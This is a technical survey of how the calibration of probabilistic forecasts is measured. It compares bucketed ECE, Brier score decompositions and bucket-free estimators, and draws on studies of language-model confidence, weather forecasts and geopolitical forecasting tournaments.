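*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 19 language models with Jev, a commercial model, on labelling texts for qualities such as stance, humour and politeness. The language models gave a confidence from 0 to 100, while Jev picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each. With 15 equal-width buckets, the median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.157 for Jev.

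The Claude models' lead over Jev shrank with equal-count buckets. Sonnet 5, whose error had been less than half of Jev's, fell slightly behind, while Opus 5 stayed ahead with every kind of bucket. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted before the study that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models, and they were wrong with either kind of bucket. The sampling of tasks also adds uncertainty, with 95 percent intervals of 0.046 to 0.137 for Opus 5 and 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev.

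Tied values are a likely reason for the change. If the Claude models often give the same few round numbers, as the models that Dai and Wang test do, the measured error depends on how the software divides identical predictions among the buckets.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and gives 200 of the answers a confidence of exactly 80 percent. It gets 160 of these right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that value. If all 400 answers are sorted by confidence into ten equal-count buckets, each bucket holds 40, and the 80 percent answers fill five buckets if they start at a boundary.

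| Treatment of the 200 tied answers | Observed frequencies | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| All in one bucket | 80% | 0 points |
| Random split into five buckets | Typically within 6 points of 80% | About 4.5 points |
| Split with wrong answers sorted first | 0% in one bucket, 100% in four | 32 points |

The third result is as bad as giving every answer its own bucket. An evaluator can produce it accidentally when sorting pairs of confidence and outcome, because many sorting routines break ties in the first value by comparing the second. Keeping tied answers in file order can also cause problems. If the file lists the texts class by class, each bucket contains mostly one class, and the gaps reflect how hard the classes are.

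Random splitting alone probably does not explain the whole change. Each task has at most 500 texts. With 500, a calibrated model that is right 80 percent of the time would have an ECE of about 0.03 from noise if its answers were spread over five buckets, and about 0.055 if they were spread evenly over 15. That increase of about 0.025 is smaller than the original gap of 0.082 between Sonnet 5 and Jev. Unless Jev's error also fell, the rest of the change must come from real errors that had cancelled in the equal-width buckets or from a split related to the outcomes. Jev's probabilities should rarely tie, so the treatment of ties would hardly affect its score.

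Equal-count buckets worked well in the simulations because the beta distributions that Roelofs and colleagues used never repeat a value. Stated confidences often repeat, so an evaluator who uses equal-count buckets for them should put all predictions with the same confidence in the same bucket.

### Fifteen buckets or ten

The number of buckets alone can determine whether two methods look different. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, using models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. For the first, the model chose one of five phrases, from certain to no idea, and the researchers mapped each phrase to a probability. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model answers. The third was the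 agreement among ten sampled answers. All the buckets had equal widths.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, 15 buckets | ECE, 10 buckets | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The probe's ECE was 0.013 higher than that of stated confidence with 15 buckets, but only 0.001 higher with 10. The order of the three sources stayed the same, but stated confidence would seem clearly better calibrated than the probe to a reader who saw only the 15-bucket results, and equal to it with 10 buckets.

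The probe's ECE is close to what chance alone would produce. A calibrated forecaster with the same Brier score and 842 predictions would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.041 with 15 buckets and 0.034 with 10, and chance typically moves the result about 0.008 from the expected value. Neither of the probe's values is clear evidence of miscalibration, and most of the drop from 0.050 with 15 buckets to 0.034 with 10 could be because wider buckets are less noisy. The agreement rates have an ECE well above the chance level with both numbers of buckets, so they are less well calibrated than the probe.

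It also has the best Brier score of the three, because its resolution is twice that of stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues explain that stated confidence gets its low ECE by staying near the overall share of right answers, which was 28 percent. No choice of buckets would raise the ECE of such a forecaster much, since its predictions lie in a narrow range where they are roughly right on average. Comparing the sources by ECE alone would favour the one that is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

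### Cancellation between kinds of question

When different kinds of question produce predictions with the same confidence, narrower buckets do not separate their errors. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports such a case in Laya, an open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option on a list. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 artificial questions, using ten equal-width buckets throughout. On questions with twelve options, its mean confidence was 95 percent and its accuracy was 72 percent. On questions with three to five options, its mean confidence was 63 percent and its accuracy was 69 percent.

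The ECE for all questions together was 0.073. When Khan and Misri computed a separate ECE for each of four kinds of question and averaged the four, they got 0.143. Only part of the difference comes from cancellation, because the plain average gives a kind with only 25 questions the same weight as one with 681. When the kinds are weighted by their number of questions, the average gaps between confidence and accuracy imply an ECE of at least 0.098, so pooling the kinds hid at least a quarter of the error.

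Correcting all questions with a single temperature raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two main kinds needed opposite changes. A separate temperature for each kind reduced the average of the four errors from 0.143 to 0.073. Even an evaluator with unlimited data and extremely narrow buckets could miss these opposite errors, since a model can be calibrated at every confidence value overall and still be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

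Splitting the data by kind of question leaves fewer answers in each bucket, so Khan and Misri first checked which of the four errors were larger than chance alone would produce. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model 300 times and set each kind's threshold at the ECE that the model exceeded in only 5 percent of runs. The threshold was about 0.05 for the kind with 681 questions and 0.20 for the kind with 25. Only the two kinds with the most questions had errors above their thresholds.

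The same check works for any choice of buckets. An evaluator keeps the model's real predictions, randomly generates an artificial outcome for each using its predicted probability, and recomputes the ECE with 10 buckets, 15 buckets, or a different rule for ties. If the ECE changes as much with the artificial outcomes as it did with the real ones, the change in the real score is not evidence of miscalibration.

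## What rounding forecasts costs in weather and world politics

Evaluators group forecasts into buckets to check calibration, but weather services and intelligence agencies also use buckets to simplify forecasts before passing them on. Replacing each forecast with one value per bucket discards information and can make the forecasts less accurate. If a weather service has forecasts between 15 and 20 percent for 40 days and announces 17.5 percent for all of them, its users cannot tell a 16 percent day from a 19 percent day. An evaluator who pools the same 40 forecasts still has the original values and can regroup them later.

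### From fixed scales to computed forecasts

Weather forecasters who estimated probabilities by judgment used short scales, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Early studies, including one by Murphy in 1971, grouped these forecasts by the exact value issued, without buckets. Murphy's split of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty assumes that forecasts are grouped this way.

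Meteorologists run a weather model many times, or run several models, and turn the spread of results into a probability that may take any value from 0 to 1. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) describes how evaluators came to calculate the three parts of the Brier score over ranges of probability instead of for each separate value. These buckets reduce noise and make it easier to compare systems that use different numbers of model runs.

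Evaluators can estimate reliability and resolution without buckets when forecasts are on a fixed scale, but they need buckets or some kind of smoothing when forecasts never repeat a value. Bucketing became so common that the meteorologist F. Atger wrote in 2004 that these estimates require categories, which Stephenson and colleagues call a misconception.

Some users receive only the categories. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued seasonal temperature forecasts in seven probability ranges of unequal width, including 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 70 to 100 percent.

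### Two extra parts of the Brier score

Murphy's three parts leave a remainder when the predictions in a bucket differ, and Stephenson and colleagues derive the two terms that account for it. Within one bucket, the mean of the squared errors equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors:

mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + Var(p − y)

The first term on the right, averaged over the buckets, is reliability. The variance of a difference splits further:

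Var(p − y) = Var(y) + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, y)

Because each outcome is 0 or 1, Var(y) is oₖ(1 − oₖ), and its weighted average over the buckets is uncertainty minus resolution. The other two terms are new, so the full formula has five parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

WBV, the within-bucket variance, is the weighted average of Var(p). It measures how much the predictions in a bucket differ from one another. WBC, the within-bucket covariance, is twice the weighted average of Cov(p, y). It is positive if the higher predictions in a bucket come true more often than the lower ones.

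The same formula gives the cost of rounding. If a forecaster replaces every prediction with the mean of its bucket, WBV and WBC become zero and the other three parts stay the same. The Brier score therefore changes by WBC − WBV. Let s be the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes against the predictions in a bucket, and V the variance of those predictions. The covariance is then sV, so rounding raises the bucket's score by

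(2s − 1)V

For a calibrated forecaster, s is 1, so rounding worsens the score by V, the variance of the predictions in the bucket. If the predictions are spread evenly across a bucket of width w, V is w²/12. Rounding everything between 15 and 20 percent to 17.5 percent therefore worsens a score of 0.144 by about 0.0002. With a bucket four times as wide, the effect is 16 times as large.

Rounding can also improve the score. In the earlier example of an overconfident forecaster, events predicted at 42 percent happened 47 percent of the time, and events predicted at 58 percent happened 53 percent of the time. The real frequency rises by 6 points while the prediction rises by 16, so s is 0.375. Rounding both predictions to 50 percent lowers the Brier score from 0.2516 to 0.25. The predictions carried information, but the forecaster exaggerated it so much that users would do better without it.

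Stephenson and colleagues prefer to count the two new terms as part of resolution, because a forecaster cannot easily remove them by recalibrating. Their "generalized resolution" is resolution − WBV + WBC. Users who receive one value per bucket lose accuracy equal to the generalized resolution minus the ordinary resolution.

### Sea temperatures in the Pacific

Stephenson and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. Seven computer models had each forecast the temperature's difference from normal on 88 dates between 1980 and 2001 for 56 locations, for a total of 4,928 yes-or-no events. For each event, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the seven forecasts and used the area above zero as the probability. The sea was warmer than normal in 2,456 cases, almost exactly half. The Brier score was 0.19, compared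 with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent.

They then calculated the usual three parts with one, two, five and ten equal-width buckets. With few buckets, the parts added up to more than the real score, by as much as 25 percent according to the paper. But with one bucket, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the sum is the uncertainty, 0.25, which is about 32 percent above the real score of 0.19. The paper's figure may come from dividing the difference, 0.06, by the larger number, which gives 24 percent.

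The two extra terms were substantial with five or fewer buckets and shrank towards zero with more. Generalized resolution varied much less with the number of buckets than ordinary resolution did. The researchers warn that the extra terms could stay large even with more buckets if a system had less skill or fewer forecasts. They also leave open whether the three parts always add up to more than the real score when there are few buckets. They don't for the overconfident forecaster, whose three parts for a bucket from 40 to 60 percent add up to 0.25, below the real score of 0.2516.

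Generalized resolution does not protect against sampling noise. If an evaluator narrowed the buckets until each held one of the 4,928 forecasts, reliability would rise to 0.19 and generalized resolution to 0.25, even for a perfectly calibrated system with the same score.

### Probability phrases in world politics

In national security, too, the standard way to check probabilities is to pool them. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, uses the example of pooling all the battles that generals said they had a 70 percent chance of winning.

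Officials often do not state a number at all. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) with this case, then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are this vague.

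Each way of expressing uncertainty can be treated as a set of buckets. US intelligence guidelines divide the scale into seven ranges, each with its own phrase, such as "even chance" for 45 to 55 percent. Low, moderate and high confidence make three buckets. "We judge that" on its own makes two, because it only implies that a statement is more likely true than false.

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasters could choose their own numbers and, much like language models, they favored round ones. Multiples of 10 percent made up 49 percent of the forecasts, and other multiples of 5 percent made up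 another 25 percent. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of participants "superforecasters".

Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bucket and recalculated the Brier score. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they recorded a loss of 25 percent for that question. They treated each question as one observation when testing for statistical significance, because forecasts on the same question share an outcome. Each cell in the table gives the mean over the questions, followed by the median.

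| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Two buckets | Three buckets | Seven equal buckets | Official seven ranges (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 / 0.121 | 31.4% / 22.1% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 / 0.162 | 15.0% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 / 0.100 | 48.6% / 30.1% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
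| Superforecasters | 0.093 / 0.032 | 562.0% / 141.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

With two or three buckets, every group lost a lot of accuracy. With seven, forecasters as a whole lost little. Their mean loss of 1.9 percent was not statistically significant, although the median loss of 1.2 percent was. Groups with better original scores lost more.

The official ranges are narrower at the ends of the scale and wider in between. This helped superforecasters most, reducing their mean loss from 40.4 to 6.1 percent. But small losses became more common. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study, found that the official ranges made forecasts worse on 72 percent of its 288 questions.

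The volunteers all gave numbers, so the study shows how much rounding those numbers would reduce accuracy, but not how well the same people would have done with phrases. This could matter because Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found in experiments with national security professionals that having to give numbers increased overconfidence, especially among those who were poor at estimating probabilities.

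### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The same increase in score is a larger percentage loss when the original score is lower. Suppose rounding adds 0.05 to a group's score on each of two questions, one with an original score of 0.01 and the other with 0.20. The losses are 500 and 25 percent, which average 262.5 percent, but the group's average score rises only 48 percent, from 0.105 to 0.155. A few easy questions with nearly perfect original forecasts can therefore dominate the mean, which is why the medians are so much lower.

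The superforecasters' mean loss of 562 percent cannot be the increase in their average score. An increase that large would raise the average from 0.093 to 0.616, but rounding to two buckets leaves only forecasts of 25 and 75 percent, which never score worse than 0.5625.

Rounding to two buckets turns every forecast into 25 or 75 percent, which never scores better than 0.0625. On a question where superforecasters originally scored 0.032, rounding therefore worsens the score by at least 95 percent, even if every forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. Much of the loss comes from moving confident forecasts a long way to the midpoint of their bucket.

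If a calibrated forecaster gives half the events a 2 percent chance and the other half 10 percent, the expected Brier score is 0.0548. Replacing both values with their mean, 6 percent, raises the score to 0.0564, which is 3 percent worse. Replacing them with 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower of two equal buckets, raises it to 0.0925, which is 69 percent worse. With seven equal buckets, the midpoint of the lowest is 7.1 percent, and the score is again only about 3 percent worse.

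The five-part formula measures the loss from rounding each forecast to its bucket's mean, so it would give a much lower figure than the study's method for forecasts that cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to bucket means and report that their conclusions held. According to the earlier draft, this reduced the losses for most groups, but they remained statistically significant.

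Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy most at the ends of the scale. With seven equal buckets, it worsened their scores in the lowest and highest ranges by 85.8 percent on average and 32.2 percent at the median, compared with 1.8 and 1.0 percent in the middle range. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts worsened scores by 3.4 percent on average but improved them by 0.5 percent at the median. The median improvement is what one would expect if many people who said 1 or 2 percent were overconfident.

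### How many buckets before the loss disappears

Friedman and colleagues also tried finer buckets. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of buckets at which the median loss was no longer statistically significant. Across 375 questions, the average was 6.1 buckets, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and 42 percent needed more than seven. Sorting the questions into 11 regions and 15 topics did little to help predict how many buckets each needed.

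They repeated the search for each forecaster. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 buckets, each about 9 percentage points wide. In a regression, an hour of training in probability added about 0.7 buckets and working in a team added about 0.4. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no significant difference once the regression accounted for forecasting skill.

These numbers describe the cost of rounding, so they are not recommendations for a reliability diagram or an ECE.

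The regression also casts some doubt on a popular claim about precise forecasts. *Tetlock and Gardner’s Superforecasting*, Collins's review of the best-known book on the tournament, reports that people who use single percentage points are more accurate than those who use multiples of five, who are more accurate than those who use multiples of ten. But careful people may both forecast well and choose finer numbers. When Friedman and colleagues accounted for skill and effort, people who used more values other than multiples of ten did not need significantly more buckets.

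### Are the extra digits empty?

The rounding results do not settle whether a superforecaster's estimates contain information finer than about 9 points, the width implied by the average of 11.3 buckets. Rounding to that width could cause a real loss that is too small for the test to detect. Collins reports the view that a superforecaster will distinguish between 63 and 65 percent.

For a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions, rounding to buckets of width w raises the Brier score by w²/12 on average. With n separate events, chance typically moves the measured increase by about w/√(18n). The average increase is twice this chance variation only when n reaches 32/w², which is 3,200 events for 10-point buckets. The study covered 380 questions, so each forecaster's result was based on at most 380 events. Outcomes are less noisy for forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, so superforecasters'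 losses are easier to detect than this calculation suggests, but the effect of rounding by a point or two would still be very hard to study.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. People who answered more questions needed more buckets, about 1.1 more for each standard deviation in the number of questions answered. The study could not separate the effect of experience from that of the test's greater statistical power. If the tournament had lasted twice as long, the average of 11.3 buckets would probably have been higher even if no one's ability had changed.

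A second problem would remain even with unlimited data, because an unchanged score after rounding doesn't show that the lost digits carried no information. By the formula (2s − 1)V, rounding to the bucket's mean leaves the score unchanged when s is one half. A forecaster with an s of one half does know which events in the bucket are more likely, but exaggerates the differences by a factor of two. If the digits carried no information, s would be zero and rounding would improve the score.

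To learn whether the digits carry information, an evaluator should therefore estimate s directly, by checking whether higher predictions within a bucket come true more often. This also takes only a quarter of the data. The table applies to a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions, and "detect" means that the expected effect is twice its chance variation.

| Bucket width | Cost of rounding | Events needed to detect the cost | Events needed to detect the slope |
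|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.00083 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 5 points | 0.00021 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| 2 points | 0.00003 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 0.00001 | 320,000 | 80,000 |

People also probably don't think in a fixed number of probability levels. A forecaster who hesitates between 10 and 15 percent may say 12, and someone whose estimates are typically off by 5 points still gives slightly higher numbers, on average, to slightly more likely events. If so, each further digit adds gradually less information but always adds some.

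### Adding noise instead of rounding

niplav (2023), a pseudonymous writer on forecasting, offers a different test in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* and argues against rounding altogether. Equal-width buckets treat 96 and 99.99999 percent as being as close together as 51 and 54.99999 percent, although the first two imply enormously different odds. Rounding can also improve a score by luck. If a forecast of 75 percent is rounded to 77 and the event happens, the score improves. In small samples, the score therefore rises and falls erratically as the rounding gets coarser.

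The proposed method converts each probability p to its log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), adds a random amount to x, and converts back. The evaluator repeats this many times, averages the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), and increases the noise until the average has dropped by 0.01. The less noise this takes, the more precise the forecasts supposedly are. On real data, the range of noise needed was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, and 1.32 and 1.19 for the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus, respectively. A range of 1.2 moves a forecast of 50 percent to anywhere between about 35 and 65 percent.

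The scores do fall smoothly as the noise increases, but the size of the fall says nothing about whether the digits are informative. In terms of the log-odds x and the outcome y, the logarithmic score is

yx − ln(1 + eˣ)

Noise that averages zero does not change the first term on average, and the second term does not contain the outcome, y. The expected drop therefore does not depend on the outcomes. An evaluator could assign the outcomes by coin toss and get the same precision, apart from random error in the simulation.

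The method measures how close the forecasts are to 50 percent. For noise spread evenly over a range of width w, the expected drop is about p(1 − p)w²/24, which is largest at 50 percent. One of niplav's test sets consists of the forecasts 80, 40, 65 and 99 percent. From these four numbers alone, the formula predicts that a drop of 0.01 takes a range of 1.23, and the simulations gave about 1.26. By the same formula, the surveys probably needed more noise than Metaculus because more of their forecasts were near 0 or 100 percent. This would also explain why niplav found that precision closely followed the original score.

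Shuffling the predictions within each bucket avoids this problem. If the evaluator randomly reassigns the predictions between 15 and 20 percent among the events in that bucket, the predictions keep the same spread but lose any connection with the outcomes. On average, the Brier score then rises by exactly WBC, the covariance term that Stephenson and colleagues derived. If the differences between predictions in the bucket carried no information about the outcomes, the expected rise would be zero. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a rise chance alone could produce.

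## Ways of pooling without fixed buckets

Several methods estimate calibration error without fixed buckets. They still pool the outcomes of different predictions, because a probability that was predicted only once cannot be tested on its own, but they differ in how they choose which predictions to pool. The following six predictions serve as an example.

| Prediction | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.196 |
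|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single bucket from 15 to 20 percent has a mean prediction of 17.05 percent and an observed frequency of 33.3 percent, a gap of 16.3 points. A calibrated forecaster would get two or more events in such a group about 27 percent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Isotonic regression and the CORP diagram

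Isotonic regression finds the frequencies that best fit the outcomes without falling as the prediction rises. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts by treating each outcome as its own frequency and merges neighbours wherever the frequency falls.

In the example, the first outcome is 0 and the second is 1, so the frequency rises and they stay separate. The third is 0, so the algorithm merges it with the second, for a frequency of 1/2. The fourth is also 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins them and the frequency drops to 1/3. The fifth is 1, which is above 1/3, so it stays separate until the algorithm merges it with the sixth, which is 0, for a frequency of 1/2. The final frequencies are 0, then 1/3 three times, then 1/2 twice. The method has in effect made three buckets, with boundaries determined by the outcomes.

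Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plot these frequencies against the predictions and call the result a CORP diagram. CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. They were responding to the instability of diagrams with fixed buckets. For example, the diagrams for 92 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width buckets. Equal-count buckets are often unstable too, typically because identical forecasts fall on both sides of a boundary.

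Another forecast for Niamey, made from the European weather centre's 52 model runs, has a CORP diagram with a long flat step. When 21 to 42 of the runs predicted rain, the forecast probability was 40 to 81 percent, but it rained about 48 percent of the time wherever in that range the forecast fell.

The method also splits the Brier score into three parts. The miscalibration part is the score of the original predictions minus the score after replacing each one with its isotonic frequency. For the six predictions, this is 0.249 − 0.194, or 0.054. The other two parts measure how well the corrected forecasts separate events from non-events and how uncertain the events are. The three parts combine to give the Brier score exactly, without the two extra terms that Stephenson and colleagues derived for buckets.

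Users choose only a scoring rule and the kind of uncertainty band to draw, not the number or width of buckets. But they must assume that the real frequency never falls as the prediction rises. The rule of Roelofs and colleagues, which adds buckets while the frequencies keep rising, relies on the same assumption. In the earlier example, events predicted at about 16 percent happened 21 percent of the time, and events predicted at about 19 percent happened 14 percent of the time. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups at 17.5 percent and find an average gap of 1.5 points instead of 5, even with unlimited data.

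The method handles repeated values well because it always keeps identical predictions together. If a language model states only 80, 90 and 95 percent and is right more often at each higher value, the method leaves the three groups separate, and the miscalibration part equals the reliability term in Murphy's formula.

Because isotonic regression chooses its boundaries after seeing the outcomes, it also fits some of the noise. If n distinct predictions are all close to q and the forecaster is calibrated, the expected miscalibration part is about

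(q(1 − q)/n) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For six predictions near 17 percent this is 0.058, slightly more than the measured 0.054. For 40 predictions it is 0.015, about four times the noise in the squared error of a single bucket.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested how accurately CORP recovers the real frequency at each prediction. They simulated calibrated forecasters with samples of 128 to 8,192 predictions and compared CORP with 5, 10 or 50 fixed buckets and with equal-count buckets whose number grew with the sample. CORP had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. Equal-count buckets improve at the same rate as CORP if their number grows as the cube root of n, so CORP's advantage over them is a constant factor. All these forecasters met CORP's assumption that the real frequency rises with the prediction. When the real frequency was nearly the same for all predictions, a very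 small number of buckets did slightly better, consistent with the formula above.

### Adding up the differences

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* replaces the reliability diagram with a running total. The evaluator sorts the predictions from lowest to highest and computes

Cₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (yⱼ − pⱼ)

The graph shows Cₖ against k/n, the share of predictions counted so far. Its slope between two points is the average outcome minus the average prediction for the cases between them. Predictions are calibrated where the graph is flat, too low where it rises, and too high where it falls.

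For the six predictions, the differences are −0.151, 0.842, −0.163, −0.171, 0.816 and −0.196. Their running total, before dividing by six, goes from −0.151 to 0.691, 0.528, 0.357, 1.173 and 0.977. The overall slope is therefore 0.977/6, or 0.163, the same gap that a single bucket gave. Over the second, third and fourth predictions, the total rises by 0.508, a slope of 0.169, which equals the gap in the isotonic step containing those three predictions.

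Each slope is thus the gap in a bucket that the reader chooses after the graph is drawn, rather than one the evaluator fixes for everyone. Someone who looks for the steepest stretch will find one even in pure noise, so the paper also defines two summary numbers that don't depend on a choice of range. The first is the graph's largest distance from zero. The second is its highest point minus its lowest, with the starting value of zero included.

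The range equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any run of neighbouring predictions. To judge its size, the evaluator divides it by the standard deviation of the final total under perfect calibration:

σₙ = (1/n) √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

In large samples, a calibrated forecaster should expect about 1.60 for the range and 1.25 for the largest distance. The six predictions give 1.44 and 1.27, so they show no sign of miscalibration. (Six is far too few for the large-sample values to be exact.)

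The test assumes that outcomes are independent. Given enough data, it can detect any fixed pattern of miscalibration that is regular enough to integrate, but it may need a very large number of predictions, because errors in opposite directions still cancel in the running total if they alternate quickly. The earlier forecaster's real chances alternate between 20 points above and 20 points below the prediction, for 25 cycles. Each half-cycle contains one fiftieth of the predictions, so the graph never moves more than 0.2/50, or 0.004, from where the half-cycle began. A calibrated forecaster's range falls to 0.004 only at about 35,000 predictions, so the test would miss this average error of 20 points with a much smaller sample.

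The comparison with buckets used ResNet18, an image classifier, on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For individual classes of 1,300 photographs, such as sunglasses or wild boar, the bucketed error varied greatly with the number of buckets. For all classes together, it stayed fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 buckets, and the paper acknowledges that bucketed errors could be decent measures there. The paper weights each bucket by its width, so a nearly empty bucket counts as much as a full one of the same width. The usual ECE weights each bucket by its number of predictions and would probably have varied less.

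### Kernel smoothing and smooth ECE

Kernel smoothing estimates the real frequency at a prediction p by averaging all the outcomes, with more weight on those whose predictions are close to p. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, write the estimate as

r̂(p) = Σⱼ k(p, pⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ k(p, pⱼ)

The kernel k sets the weights. If k is 1 when two predictions share a bucket and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary bucket frequency, so bucketing is one kind of kernel weighting. A bell curve centred on p has no bucket edges, so a small change in a prediction changes the estimate only slightly. The user or an automatic rule must still choose the curve's width.

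For the prediction of 0.171 in the example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points gives every outcome nearly the same weight, and the estimated frequency is 33 percent. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate is 31 percent. With 0.3 points, it is almost zero, because the prediction's own outcome, 0, receives nearly all the weight. The estimate then depends almost entirely on one outcome, as it would in a bucket with one prediction.

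For evenly spread predictions, a bell-curve kernel with standard deviation σ has the same sampling noise as a bucket of width 2√π·σ, or about 3.5σ. A kernel with a standard deviation of 1.4 points is therefore about as noisy as a five-point bucket. As with buckets, the user must assume that the real frequency changes little across the kernel's width.

Popordanoska and colleagues prefer smooth kernels for another reason. Their estimate changes gradually with the predictions, so a developer can include it in the quantity that training minimises. A bucketed estimate can't be used this way because it jumps when a prediction crosses a boundary. Smooth kernels also work for forecasts with several possible outcomes, where dividing up all the combinations of probabilities soon takes too many buckets to manage.

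A variant called smooth ECE, introduced by Błasiok and Nakkiran, chooses its own width. *V-ECE* gives the formula as

smECE(σ) = (1/n) ∫₀¹ |Σᵢ K(t − pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

Here K is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that all of it stays within that range. The formula spreads each difference between outcome and prediction over nearby probabilities, then adds the resulting curves, which cancel where curves of opposite sign overlap. It then measures the total area between the sum and zero.

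With a very narrow kernel, the curves don't overlap, and the result is the average single-outcome gap, 0.390 for the six predictions. With a very wide kernel, the curves merge completely, and the result is the overall gap, 0.163. The rule is to use the kernel width σ that equals the resulting error. In the example, this width is 0.163, which is wide enough to pool all six predictions, as the single bucket did.

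The width rule also determines how much noise remains. For a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions, setting the kernel width σ equal to the expected noise gives a smooth ECE of about 0.30/n^(1/3), ignoring effects near 0 and 1. With 1,000 predictions, that is about 0.030, and the kernel is as noisy as roughly nine equal-width buckets. Eight times as much data halves the kernel width, just as the cube-root rule halves the width of buckets.

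The kernel widens as the measured error grows. When the smooth ECE is 0.10, the kernel smooths about as much as a bucket 35 percentage points wide. The automatic width therefore shows the least detail for the worst calibrated forecasters, whose predictions may be much too high in one part of the scale and much too low in another.

### Multiplying neighbouring errors

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) pools only two predictions at a time. Suppose two independent events both received the prediction p and both have a real chance q. The expected product of their differences from p is

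E[(Y − p)(Y′ − p)] = (q − p)²

Squaring a single difference would add the noise term q(1 − q). Multiplying two independent differences avoids it, because chance deviations in one are unrelated to those in the other. When predictions never repeat, the estimator uses the next prediction in sorted order as the second event:

(1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

For the six predictions this is −0.089. The quantity that it estimates cannot be negative, so the result gives no sign of miscalibration.

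The method has no settings to choose, and its average estimate never exceeds the true squared error. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of all the rises and falls in the gap between true and predicted probability across the whole scale. The basic version assumes that no two predictions are equal, but an appendix extends it to ties.

This estimator works well for the forecaster whose error changes direction every half-cycle. With 1,000 predictions, only 49 of the 999 neighbouring pairs straddle a change of direction. The expected estimate is 0.036, with a chance variation of about 0.007, and the true squared error is 0.04. Detecting the same pattern with the running total would have taken tens of thousands of predictions.

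However, estimates from pairs are noisy. For a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18/√n, the same as the noise-corrected bucketed estimator of Kumar and colleagues with three predictions per bucket. If a forecaster is wrong by 5 points everywhere, an evaluator needs about 21,000 predictions for the expected effect to be twice the chance variation. With ten noise-corrected buckets, the evaluator needs about 650. The ranking estimator is better than buckets at finding errors that alternate quickly in direction, but much worse at finding small errors in one direction.

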